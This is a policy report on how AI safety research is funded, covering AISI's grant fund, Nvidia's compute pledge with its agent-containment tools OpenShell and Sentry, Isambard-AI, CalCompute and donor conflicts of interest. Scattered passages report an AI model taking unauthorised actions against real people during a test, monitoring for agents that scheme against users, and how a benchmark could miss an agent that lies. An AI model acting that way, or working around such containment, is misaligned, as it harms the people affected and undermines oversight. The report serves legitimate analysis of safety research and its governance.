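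The Alignment Project also publishes more about how it works. Before the first deadline, AISI published its criteria, the stages of assessment, the rules on costs and a long list of answers to applicants' questions. It later published the number of applications, the number shortlisted and a full list of awards. The Forum published the names of the 11 recipients, their project titles and the total, but not the size of each grant. Both funds could disclose more about their donors. The Alignment Project does not state the value of two of its four corporate contributions, and the AI Safety Fund does not state the value of any.

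The AI Safety Fund's topics are closer to the donors' immediate problems. Its call for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting engineered proteins that imitate dangerous ones, and the University of Illinois is measuring the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, it also used the fund to support the non-profit SecureBio in testing whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses.

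Developers need tests like these to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a shared test saves each company the cost of building its own. Governments and the public also benefit. The choice of topics therefore fits donors who want usable results, but it doesn't show that they avoided topics that might embarrass them. One grant went to Apollo Research for software that monitors AI agents for scheming against their users, which could easily reveal problems in a donor's model.

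The Alignment Project supports more basic research, in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and much of it may have no use for years. The difference probably reflects who runs each fund as much as who donates, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft support both kinds of work.

### AISI tests the companies that support its fund

AISI's main job is to test the most advanced AI models, usually before release, and tell governments about the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers it tests, also back its fund. Testing is voluntary, so AISI needs their cooperation as well. On the fund's website, AISI tells potential recruits about its "priority access to top models" and the senior staff it has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

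Early access to the companies' models matters more to AISI than their donations do. The donations go to outside researchers, while the science ministry pays for the institute itself. Without OpenAI's donations, there would be fewer grants. But AISI would lose much of its purpose if OpenAI stopped sharing its models early, because it could then examine them only once customers were using them. AISI would therefore have a reason to avoid offending the companies even if none of them had donated to the fund.

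Events in September 2026 showed that AISI could easily lose access to new AI models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without first submitting it to AISI, which it had never done before, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI did test OpenAI's new model that week. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The US government dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

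Pressure from the US government is a likelier explanation for Anthropic's decision than retaliation, although the decision came about a month after AISI disclosed a serious incident involving one of the company's models. The US had banned exports of the earlier generation of the model over the summer, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to give more organisations access to the new one. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the episode shows that a company can support AISI's fund and still leave AISI without a model to test.

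In October 2026 AISI (2026) reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions against real people during a test in July. AISI published this finding even though it was plainly bad for Anthropic, which had backed the Alignment Project since its launch. AISI partly blamed the conditions of its own test, but it also examined how the model's alignment had failed. Its researchers reported that the problems were particularly prominent in that model, although they found similar results in other companies' models (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

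One such report is weak evidence of how AISI treats its donors in general, partly because this incident would have been hard to keep quiet. As AISI explained in its August *Incident Report*, it had run the test itself, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. People outside the institute were affected, and a cover-up could have harmed AISI more than the disclosure did. Anthropic also cooperated, and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's October report. A finding that the company disputed, and that AISI could have dropped without anyone noticing, would be much stronger evidence.

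The case is only weak evidence that AISI is independent. Suppose an independent institute had a 95% chance of publishing such a report, and one that favoured its donors still had an 80% chance because the incident was so hard to hide. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that AISI was independent should then raise that estimate to 54%. These probabilities are guesses, but the change stays small unless a biased institute would have been much less likely to publish.

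Researchers also have no way to count the reports that AISI may have softened, delayed or never written. Google is not on the Alignment Project's list of backers, so researchers could compare AISI's reports on Google's models with its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Any difference would be hard to interpret because there are so few companies and their models differ in how safe they are. All three companies control AISI's access to their models, so the comparison could show only the effect of donations.

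The government could separate the two roles by moving the fund to UK Research and Innovation, which already belongs to the coalition. The people who raise money from AI companies would then work in a different organisation from those who test the companies' models. AISI's alignment researchers could still advise grantees, but the institute would lose some of its influence over the field. It would also continue to depend on the companies for access to their models, unless Parliament required the companies to submit them for testing.

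## Nvidia's $250 million computing pledge to British AI safety research

Nvidia's pledge to British AI safety research has a stated value about seven times that of the whole Alignment Project, but it consists entirely of computing power. Nvidia announced the pledge before choosing the companies that will run the machines.

### What Nvidia promised and what it left open

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the pledge on 14 October 2026. Nvidia described it in a press release as a "compute donation valued at $250 million over five years", according to Targeted News Service. UK-based cloud companies in Nvidia's partner network are to provide researchers with $50 million of computing a year on machines in Britain (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*).

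Most of the computing is for the wider safety research community, and a smaller part is for three named recipients, which webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) describes:

- The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which the University of Oxford leads, works on AI systems that learn, adapt and work alongside people.
- The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), which University College London (UCL) leads, explores new open-source designs for AI models and ways to make AI easier to develop and use.
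- Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics.

Going by these descriptions, BOLD and SOFAIR are not mainly safety laboratories. A better way for an AI system to keep learning could make it more capable without making it safer. Nvidia says the computing is only for research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. But it is unclear who will decide which experiments qualify, or how researchers outside the three named groups will apply. The UK AI Security Institute is not a named recipient, though its researchers might count as part of the wider community.

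According to Dina, Nvidia said it still had to agree on the providers, the technical architecture (including the type of chip and the links between chips) and the commercial terms (including the price). Nvidia therefore put a value on the gift before knowing what it would pay for it. All three undecided points affect what researchers get.

Imperial's student newspaper reported on 22 October that the college had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). By early December, neither Nvidia nor the universities appeared to have announced a provider, a contract or a first allocation. Seven weeks is not long for negotiations between a chipmaker, several cloud companies and three universities, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence of trouble.

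### What $50 million a year buys

At late-November rental rates, the pledge would buy very different amounts of computing on two Nvidia chips, the older H100 and the newer B300. The last column of the table assumes that Nvidia gets a discount for committing to five years. It applies the 60% ratio that Ornn's analysts estimated for H100 contracts to both chips.

| Chip and hourly price | GPU-hours a year | Chips running all year | Chips running all year at a five-year rate |
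|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.95 | 16.9 million | 1,935 | 3,225 |
| B300 at $10.85 | 4.6 million | 526 | 877 |

A B300 does far more work in an hour than an H100, so the lower numbers in the second row don't mean researchers would get less done. Even without a discount, the pledge would cover 1,935 H100s, more than the 1,360 chips of that generation at the five US university centres that serve NAIRR. The 526 B300s would fill about 65 eight-chip servers, roughly one for every project the Alignment Project funded. A safety group could use one of these servers to fine-tune a large open-weight model or run it as an agent through thousands of trials. All 526 chips together would be far too few to train a model like those of the leading companies.

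Nvidia should be able to get a much lower rate than $10.85 per chip per hour. In September 2025, Nvidia and two cloud companies, Nscale and CoreWeave, announced investments of up to £11 billion in British data centres with 120,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300 (GamesBeat, *Nvidia partners with Nscale on 300,000 GPU AI infrastructure project*). That is about £92,000, or $123,000, per chip. An Nvidia executive said the sum covers land, power and operations as well as the chips (City AM, *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*). At $10.85 an hour, a chip in constant use would earn back $123,000 in less than 16 months.

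Researchers could also get much less than the table suggests. If Nvidia valued its gift at a list price like Google's $11.06 an hour for an H100, $50 million would cover only 516 H100s for a year.

### How much of the money could return to Nvidia

Dina points out that Nvidia is paying for access to computing that its partners sell and that runs on Nvidia chips. Some of the money could therefore come back to Nvidia as chip orders.

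Suppose Nvidia pays its partners the full $250 million in cash, and they buy new H100 machines only for this research. As in the earlier estimates, each machine costs $40,000 per chip and lasts five years. Suppose also that all $40,000 goes to Nvidia. If the rent is lower, the partners must supply more chips for the same money, so Nvidia sells more hardware.

| | Rent of $2.95 an hour | Five-year rate of $1.77 an hour |
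|---|---|---|
| H100s running for five years | 1,935 | 3,225 |
| Sales that return to Nvidia | $77 million | $129 million |
| Nvidia's gross profit on those sales, at 70–75% | $54–58 million | $90–97 million |
| Cost of the pledge after that profit | $192–196 million | $153–160 million |

Between 31% and 52% of the money would return to Nvidia as sales. But Nvidia has to pay to make the hardware, so only the profit on those sales reduces the cost of the gift. On these assumptions, the pledge would cost Nvidia at least $153 million, or 61% of its stated value.

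The returns would probably be smaller, because some of the $40,000 would go to other companies, such as server makers. Partners would also be more likely to buy newer chips. If they supplied 877 B300s at $123,000 each, and half the money went to Nvidia, its sales would come to only $54 million.

The pledge might bring Nvidia no extra sales. Nvidia had announced the year before that its partners planned to have new British data centres running by the end of 2026, so the partners may serve the researchers with machines they have already bought. Nvidia also gains no extra sale if chips are scarce and another customer would have taken the same ones.

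The amount Nvidia pays its partners could change the result even more. It is unclear how Nvidia calculated the $250 million. If it counted H100 time at $11.06 an hour but paid its partners $2.95, it would spend only $67 million, before counting any profit on hardware. Nvidia may also own shares in the chosen partner, as it does in CoreWeave, and would then benefit from the partner's profit on the deal. The table also leaves out anything researchers buy later because they have learned Nvidia's tools.

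Some of the money from a cash gift would also return to Nvidia, because universities that spent it on computing would probably rent mostly Nvidia chips. But they would not have to use a cloud company that Nvidia had chosen.

### Safety research with Nvidia's own tools

According to Dina, the research will cover secure agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats, using two Nvidia products, OpenShell and Sentry. Both are part of Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which the company launched on 28 September, just over two weeks before the pledge.

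An agent that can read files, send messages and run programs can do damage by mistake, because someone has tricked it, or because it pursues its task in an unintended way. Developers train models to avoid this, but the training is imperfect, so OpenShell adds limits outside the model (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). It runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and services. It also checks the agent's outgoing requests against rules and records what the agent does. A person can review the record and decide whether to grant the agent further permissions.

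Sentry is an optional second layer that runs on a separate Nvidia processor, the BlueField-4. Its isolation from the agent's software should make it much harder for a misbehaving agent to disable. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this research. If a British university finds a weakness in OpenShell, Nvidia can fix it before it harms a customer. In early December Nvidia announced more infrastructure and software for controlling agents. The gift therefore fits two of the explanations for corporate giving: building a market and using the results.

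Others would benefit as well. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform, and their customers could be safer if researchers found its flaws. OpenShell is open source and can be extended to computing platforms from Arm and Intel, so other companies can use improvements to it. But Sentry needs Nvidia's hardware, so a laboratory that builds its experiments around Sentry cannot easily repeat them on a competitor's machines, and a company that wants the same protection has to buy the processor.

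The timing also fits the reputation explanation. Cyberattacks by AI agents, including one on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had led to months of public debate, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026). About 300 experts had signed an open letter calling for stricter, internationally coordinated regulation. But the attacks also made the research more urgent, so a company that cared only about the research might have made the pledge at the same time.

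### The single-vendor objection

Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, objected that researchers who work mainly with one vendor's tools may produce "benchmarks that reflect that stack" (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems, and a stack is the combination of hardware and software someone uses.

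A university could test whether agents stay within their permissions by running each one inside OpenShell. The easiest score to calculate would be the number of forbidden requests in OpenShell's records. An agent that lied to its user but made no forbidden requests would get a perfect score. A rival safety system might keep agents under control by giving them fewer tools, but still score badly because it doesn't produce the records the test needs. If governments or large customers adopted the test, companies would have a reason to install Nvidia's software to pass it.

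Researchers tend to measure what their tools record, and a group with free computing on one system has little reason to spend months adapting its test to others. Even if everyone acts in good faith, this could narrow the idea of safety to whether security software can contain an agent. Containment matters, but so does whether the model is honest and tries to do what people want.

The objection is a prediction, because the pledge has not yet produced any benchmarks. How serious the problem becomes will depend on the type of research. A finding about how a model responds to a misleading instruction should hold on any maker's chips, since the model does almost exactly the same calculations, but how quickly a watchdog stops an agent depends heavily on the hardware. British researchers already relied on Nvidia's chips before the donation, and the country's Isambard-AI supercomputer runs on them.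 Using Nvidia's safety software as well is a more important change, because that software helps determine which failures researchers see.

Bandyopadhyay proposed that the AI Security Institute and its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, insist on open publication. He also wanted them to tie the work to the national evaluation agenda, so that Britain, more than Nvidia, decides what counts as a safe agent.

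Open publication would help outsiders see where a benchmark depends on Nvidia's software, provided that researchers released their code as well as their papers. To fix a biased benchmark, someone would still have to adapt the test to other systems and run it. The ministry could pay for that work, and a budget equal to 5% of Nvidia's annual gift would be $2.5 million a year.

If the institute used the national agenda to list the most important failures, including deception, before the research began, researchers would find it harder to test only what OpenShell records. But neither the institute nor the ministry is paying for the computing, so they cannot simply impose conditions. They have the most influence before Nvidia and its partners sign contracts, because Nvidia presumably wants the government's continued support. Ministers gave up some of that influence by welcoming the pledge before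 its terms existed.

Nvidia, ministers and the universities do not seem to have replied publicly to Bandyopadhyay. Their general statements do not answer him:

- Huang said that AI capability and safety must advance together and praised Britain's scientific rigour.
- The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the pledge a vote of confidence in British research. He said it would help build a "distinctly British AI future", an aim he linked to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies.
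- The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it would help British researchers lead.

For much of the work on agents, Nvidia could reasonably reply that researchers are free to inspect OpenShell, change it and adapt it to other hardware. That reply would not hold for experiments that need Sentry. The research would still depend on American chips and probably on American safety software, although Narayan could point out that the machines will be in Britain, which makes it easier to keep sensitive research data there.

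### Nvidia's and AMD's other British commitments

Nvidia's safety pledge is a small part of what chipmakers have promised Britain since 2025, and most of the rest is investment. The $250 million is about £187 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant.

| Date | Company | Commitment | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia, Nscale and CoreWeave | Data centres with 120,000 Blackwell chips | Up to £11 billion |
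| September 2025 | Nvidia | Investment in British AI start-ups, in collaboration with five venture capital firms | £2 billion |
| June 2026 | AMD | Five-year programme that includes stakes in British start-ups | Up to £2 billion |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | Five years of computing for safety research | About £187 million |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | Stakes in five start-ups | Undisclosed |

In June 2025, Nvidia and the British government agreed on a memorandum about AI skills and research. The government hoped it would support training, encourage new tools and widen access to simulation and testing technology, according to uktech.news (2025). Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, called the deal a real step forward but said the country also had to think about its long-term resilience. That month Huang and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, declared that Britain would be an "AI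 maker, not an AI taker", according to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, made its pledge at London Tech Week a year later. At the same event, Nvidia showed what British companies had built with its technology but pledged no new money, according to Dina. It announced the safety gift and the five stakes in October. Competition with AMD may have influenced the timing, though Huang was also touring Paris, London and Berlin and announcing investments in each country.

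Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) reported Nvidia's stakes in the British companies the day after the safety pledge. The technology journalist Mike Butcher argued that all five companies suit Nvidia's strategy (Butcher, 2026, *Jensen's Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups*). Foresight sells software that helps companies build data centres faster, which would let them install Nvidia's chips sooner. Riverlane, which works on correcting errors in quantum computers, has shown how GPUs can speed up part of that process. Hiverge develops software that improves algorithms, including those for training AI. Boltz and Prima Mente build AI models for biology, which need a lot of computing power. Nvidia described Boltz as London-based, but Butcher found that funding databases and Boltz's own launch coverage placed it in Boston.

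Butcher's separate commentary, *Comment* (2026), points out that Nvidia's portfolio increasingly overlaps with the government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. The first companies the fund supported included Prima Mente and Ineffable Intelligence, and Nvidia already had a stake in the latter. Butcher thinks this suits both sides, because Nvidia's investments make the government's choices look sound, while companies that taxpayers support become users of Nvidia's technology. The overlap also gives the government a financial interest in companies that need a steady supply of Nvidia's chips, which donated research time does not.

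Butcher expects the safety donation to win Nvidia goodwill with the government that hosts the AI Security Institute. Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the trading firm IG, made a similar prediction to Koopman and said the announcements showed a firm commitment to AI safety. Both are giving opinions about a likely effect, and neither identifies a decision the government has changed.

It is hard to tell how much of Nvidia's European spending is new. In Paris, the day before the safety pledge, Huang promised $2 billion of European investments within a week. According to Dina, Nvidia did not say whether the British computing counted towards that sum. Nvidia has also not published a breakdown of the $8 billion it says it put into Europe over the previous year. A week later, Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) referred to a $10 billion European pledge, which equals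 the sum of the two earlier figures and so may include money Nvidia had already spent.

The stated value of AMD's pledge is more than ten times that of Nvidia's safety gift, but AMD can expect a return on its stakes in start-ups. AMD does not appear to have offered chips to the same safety researchers, though this could help reduce their reliance on a single vendor by letting them check their benchmarks on two makers' hardware.

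## Computing that governments buy themselves: Isambard-AI and CalCompute

Fifteen months before Nvidia's pledge, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government paid for all of it. California plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but its legislature does not seem to have provided any money yet. A government that buys its own machines can decide who uses them without consulting a donor. It also has to pay for them, wait for construction and replace the chips as they age.

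### Who uses Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI opened on 17 July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. The university runs the machine, which it developed with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. It cost £225 million to build, and the government is also paying £75 million for five years of running costs, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*.

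Each of Isambard-AI's GH200 chips combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. Running nonstop, the machine supplies 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, four times as many as the H100-generation chips at the five US university centres that serve NAIRR.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) handles the main application routes, which Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes. The table lists these routes and two others for bodies the government has chosen to support.

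| Route | Who can use it | GPU-hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Anyone whose project fits the government's priorities for AI in science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
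| Sovereign AI Fund | Start-ups the fund supports | Up to 1 million | Not given |
| Dedicated track | AISI | Not given | Not given |

The largest Open Access award is enough to run 160 chips continuously for a year, about 3% of the machine. A Gateway award is much smaller, roughly what each Alignment Project grantee would get if AWS's credits were valued at list price and divided equally. As with NAIRR, researchers have to fund salaries from other sources.

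Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for applications was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

When a government owns the computers, it influences the research agenda in place of a donor. The Open Access priorities include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology, but not AI safety. A university safety group may therefore receive only a smaller award unless its work also fits one of those fields. UKRI and the science ministry can also pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, though they promise as much notice as possible.

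### How much of the machine goes to safety research

Safety was one of the reasons for building Isambard-AI. Isambard's published grant terms include continuing support for research that informs "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", alongside other work by universities and non-profits. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI dedicated access and lets the institute decide how to use its share. The government does not seem to have published the size of that share, or how much computing other safety researchers receive.

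Nvidia's pledge would pay for H100s equal to about 9% of Isambard-AI's chips at a list price like Google's, or about 36% at late-November rental rates. The gift would therefore give safety research more computing than Isambard-AI does if the missing figure, safety research's share of the machine, is below 9%, and less if that share is above 36%.

Dedicated access makes AISI less dependent on the companies it tests. A developer cannot cut off AISI's computing after a critical report, although it can still refuse to share its next model.

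### The supplier stays

Public money paid for Isambard-AI, but the sale still helped Nvidia build its market and reputation, as a donation might have. Researchers learn Nvidia's tools, and the company gets publicity. An Nvidia executive praised the machine in the university's first-anniversary announcement, and Nvidia promotes it on its blog as a project built with the company's help.

The government can choose another supplier next time, and to some extent it already has. Its other machine, Dawn at the University of Cambridge, had about 1,024 Intel chips in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith at Cambridge instead of Dawn, and the programme added AMD to its partners in August. The roadmap promises a broad range of vendors, but all of these chipmakers are large American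 companies.

### Is it cheaper to build or to rent?

The case for public ownership rests partly on cost. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) compares the cost of Summit, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge, with that of renting the same number of V100 chips from Amazon for five years. It puts Summit's cost at about $192 million, including construction, engineering, maintenance and interest. The Amazon estimate extends the company's cheapest three-year plan to five years and applies a 10% discount that one large university had negotiated.

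If researchers used all 27,648 chips constantly, renting would cost 7.5 times as much as Summit, or about $1.4 billion. If use rose and fell sharply during the working week, with nothing running at other times, renting would cost 2.8 times as much. To match Summit's cost under constant use, the government would have needed an 88% discount.

The comparison probably understates the cost of ownership. It includes Summit's maintenance contract but may leave out other running costs, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged. The Oak Ridge facility requested $225 million in 2021 to operate all its systems. Assuming Summit's power, building and staff cost $50 million a year, renting would have cost 3.3 times as much as owning under constant use and 1.2 times as much under fluctuating use.

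Other studies that the Stanford team cited also favoured ownership. Compute Canada, which ran shared machines for Canadian researchers, found that commercial clouds cost four to ten times as much as its own clusters. The white paper's estimate went against the commercial interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were among the donors of money and cloud computing to the Stanford institute behind it.

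Price changes since then have greatly altered the result. Isambard-AI's £300 million is about $402 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its British grant. Spread over five years, that is $1.68 for each GPU-hour the machine can supply. The next table compares this with the H100 prices used earlier.

| Way of renting | Price per GPU-hour | Relative to Isambard-AI at constant use |
|---|---|---|
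| Google's list price | $11.06 | 6.6 times |
| Rental index, late November 2026 | $2.95 | 1.8 times |
| Estimated five-year contract | $1.77 | 1.05 times |

At list price, the gap between renting and owning is nearly as large as the one Stanford found. A government that shopped around would pay much less to rent, and with a five-year contract only about 5% more than the cost of owning. The two comparisons are not exactly alike, because Isambard-AI's total includes running costs and Summit's mostly does not. The rental prices may also be for chips without a supercomputer's fast links.

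### A break-even calculation

Unlike a customer renting by the hour, an owner pays for idle hours. The break-even utilisation is the share of hours a machine must be busy for owning to cost the same as renting. It equals the machine's total cost per hour it can supply, divided by the hourly rental price. For Isambard-AI over five years, this is $1.68 divided by $2.95, or 57%.

The result depends heavily on how long the machine lasts. In the table, running costs are £15 million a year and the rental price is $2.95 throughout.

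| Service life | Cost per available GPU-hour | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $2.53 | 86% |
| Five years | $1.68 | 57% |
| Seven years | $1.32 | 45% |

Ho and colleagues assumed in their fluctuating case that chips used to train AI models sit idle 30% of the time. If Isambard-AI were in use 70% of the time, each hour of use over five years would cost $2.41, or 18% less than renting at the index price. But if rents averaged $2 an hour over those years, it would have to be in use 84% of the time to break even, so owning would cost more than renting at 70% use.

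Oversubscription suggests that Isambard-AI is busy, but projects can win hours and then use them slowly. The government would need to publish actual utilisation to show how busy the machine is. Utilisation hardly affects how buying compares with a five-year contract, because a government that had reserved the chips would also pay for idle hours. The choice between buying and reserving would depend more on control and on who bears the risk that prices fall.

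### CalCompute: a plan without a budget

CalCompute would be a public cloud for research in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It regulates large AI developers and provides for a consortium to design CalCompute. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, included a similar plan but never became law.

The California Legislature gave the consortium 14 unpaid members. The state's Secretary of Government Operations appoints four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Companies have no reserved seats, though a technology expert employed by a company could be appointed.

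The consortium must propose a governance structure, possible funding sources and a way to choose users. It must also estimate the cost and describe any planned partnership with a company. Its report is due by 1 January 2027, after which it dissolves. CalCompute, preferably housed within the University of California, must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it. Donated cloud credits could supplement this platform but not replace it.

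None of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, has been nominating members for the consortium and campaigning for the funds. The State of California's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026), a chapter of the 2026–27 budget summary, includes $1 million to expand a state-built AI assistant but lists nothing for CalCompute. Legislators could have funded CalCompute elsewhere, but by early December there was no sign that they had. The consortium is therefore very unlikely to meet its deadline.

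Private groups have begun some of the work. A non-profit called CalCompute, which is not a government agency, has sought donations to write a framework report. It says the report is due to the legislature, but the law gives the job of writing it to the consortium.

*Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some California colleges are also setting up their own data centres and AI products. The University of California is discussing an expansion of such alternatives while it continues to work with commercial providers, so it may acquire more computing of its own even if CalCompute never gets a budget.

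### The donation clause

Under SB 53, if CalCompute is set up within the University of California, the university "may receive private donations for the purposes of implementing CalCompute". The clause sets no upper limit on donations, does not require their disclosure and does not exclude gifts from the large developers that the same law regulates.

The combination does not look like a bargain over the rules. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an archived draft, already contains the clause. The bill then covered CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and legislators added the developers' other main duties later. The University of California also accepts private gifts for many other purposes, so the clause may do little more than confirm that it can accept them for CalCompute.

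It could still create a conflict of interest. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, CalCompute would support safety testing and other AI research, so academics might test a developer's models on machines the developer had helped to buy. If the cluster cost as much as Isambard-AI, a gift the size of Anthropic's $150 million pledge to the Genesis Mission would cover 37% of the five-year bill. Legislators considering changing developers' duties would then know that one of those developers was paying for a large part of a state project.

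The conflict would be less direct than AISI's, because AISI itself tests companies that support its fund. In California, developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the university. The donation clause also has no effect without an appropriation, so public money has to come first. The consortium could reduce the remaining risk by recommending that the university publish every gift, limit any one donor's share and refuse gifts with conditions on research.

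### Taxes, levies and compulsory contributions

Britain pays for Isambard-AI out of general public spending. California could do the same, and it has a new source of revenue from the technology sector. From January 2027 the state will extend its sales tax to downloaded software, which it expects to raise $900 million a year for its general budget from 2027–28. A machine like Isambard-AI would cost about $80 million a year, or 9% of that revenue. But research computing would have to compete with schools and health care for money in every budget, and CalCompute has so far not secured funding this way.

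A levy on AI companies or their chips, such as the GPU tax that Jones suggested, could provide a separate source of funding. A 1% levy on the £11 billion of data centres that Nvidia and its partners announced for Britain would raise £110 million, more than a third of Isambard-AI's five-year cost. Companies might pass the levy on to customers, including universities that rent the same chips, or build their data centres abroad.

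California already uses money from particular industries to fund some public services, with mixed results. A fund linked to its register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, helps pay for a platform where people can ask for their data to be deleted. The state also planned to fund its hemp programme from fees, but the industry was too small, so it had to add $8.4 million from the general budget. AI companies have far more money than hemp growers, but a levy on new data centres would raise little when construction slowed.

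Governments could also require developers to pay into a neutral pool, in proportion to their revenue or their use of computing, and let an independent body spend the money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a jointly owned insurer that would work in a similar way. A compulsory pool would prevent free-riding, and no company could expect special gratitude for a payment required by law. Cash would work better than contributions in kind, which would bring back the problems of list prices and lock-in.

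Companies would presumably lobby over the formula and ask for seats on the board. Compulsory payments might also replace some of their voluntary gifts, so the pool would add less than its full amount. A government whose research budget grew with the industry's revenue would also have a reason to favour that growth.

### Speed and ageing hardware

None of these sources of money would make a public machine quick to build. Isambard-AI took just under two years, which the University of Bristol calls unprecedented in *Bristol is home to the world’s fastest university-based supercomputer*. Ho and colleagues also expected about two years, plus the time to choose a contractor. Britain is also renting computing power, and its government published a call for cloud access in July 2026. In California, the delay so far has been political. Legislators first proposed the cluster nearly three years ago.

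Chips also age while researchers are using them. Isambard-AI had the same chips in April 2026 as at its launch, and Nvidia's newer B300 is much faster. A member of Parliament asked when the government had bought the chips in its two machines, and Narayan replied that his department did not hold the individual dates centrally. Older chips can still do useful work, and the US Department of Energy has typically kept its supercomputers for about seven years, but the owner has to plan for their replacement. In July 2025 the UK government admitted that most of its public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

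In the roadmap, the government promises regular replacement and more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, the programme that includes Isambard-AI, twentyfold by 2030. Capacity would rise from 21 to 420 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Isambard-AI cost £225 million and provides most of the first 21 exaflops, at roughly £11 million each. At £1 billion, the next 399 would cost about £2.5 million each, so the plan depends on the price per exaflop falling by about three-quarters. Much of that fall may be only nominal, achieved by newer chips doing less precise calculations, which are faster and suit many AI tasks but not all scientific ones.

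## What studies show about industry funding and the choice of research questions

When computers are bought with public money, donors have no say in who uses them. How much this matters depends on how donors would otherwise influence the research. A donation might change the results researchers report, the questions they choose or which researchers are heard in public debate. The best evidence is about reported results and comes from drug trials. A donor of computing time seems more likely to affect the choice of questions, for which the evidence is weaker.

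### Influence without instructions

Researchers make many small choices, such as what to compare, which measure to report, how to word the conclusion and whether to publish at all. Someone who hopes for a second year of free computing can favour the donor in each one without falsifying anything. For example, a researcher could describe a model that gives dangerous advice in 3% of conversations as largely safe or as unfit for unsupervised use.

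A donation can also narrow the choice of research questions through self-censorship. A researcher may drop a study that might embarrass the donor, without the donor's knowledge. The researcher may even be wrong about what the donor would mind.

Selection can have the same effect even when all researchers keep working on the subjects they chose. Suppose 100 researchers write two papers a year each. Half study whether AI agents stay within their permissions, and the rest study whether chatbots make users dependent. If a company gives computing power to 20 of those who study permissions, and they can then write four papers a year, the share of papers about permissions rises from 50% to 58%. An independent panel can stop a donor from picking its favourites, but applicants may still censor themselves.

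Funding also affects who speaks in public debates. Well-funded researchers have more papers, students and conference talks, and journalists and legislators tend to call researchers who have these. Bertrand and colleagues found a similar effect among non-profits, which became more likely to comment on the same rules as their donors after receiving foundation grants.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris quietly looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

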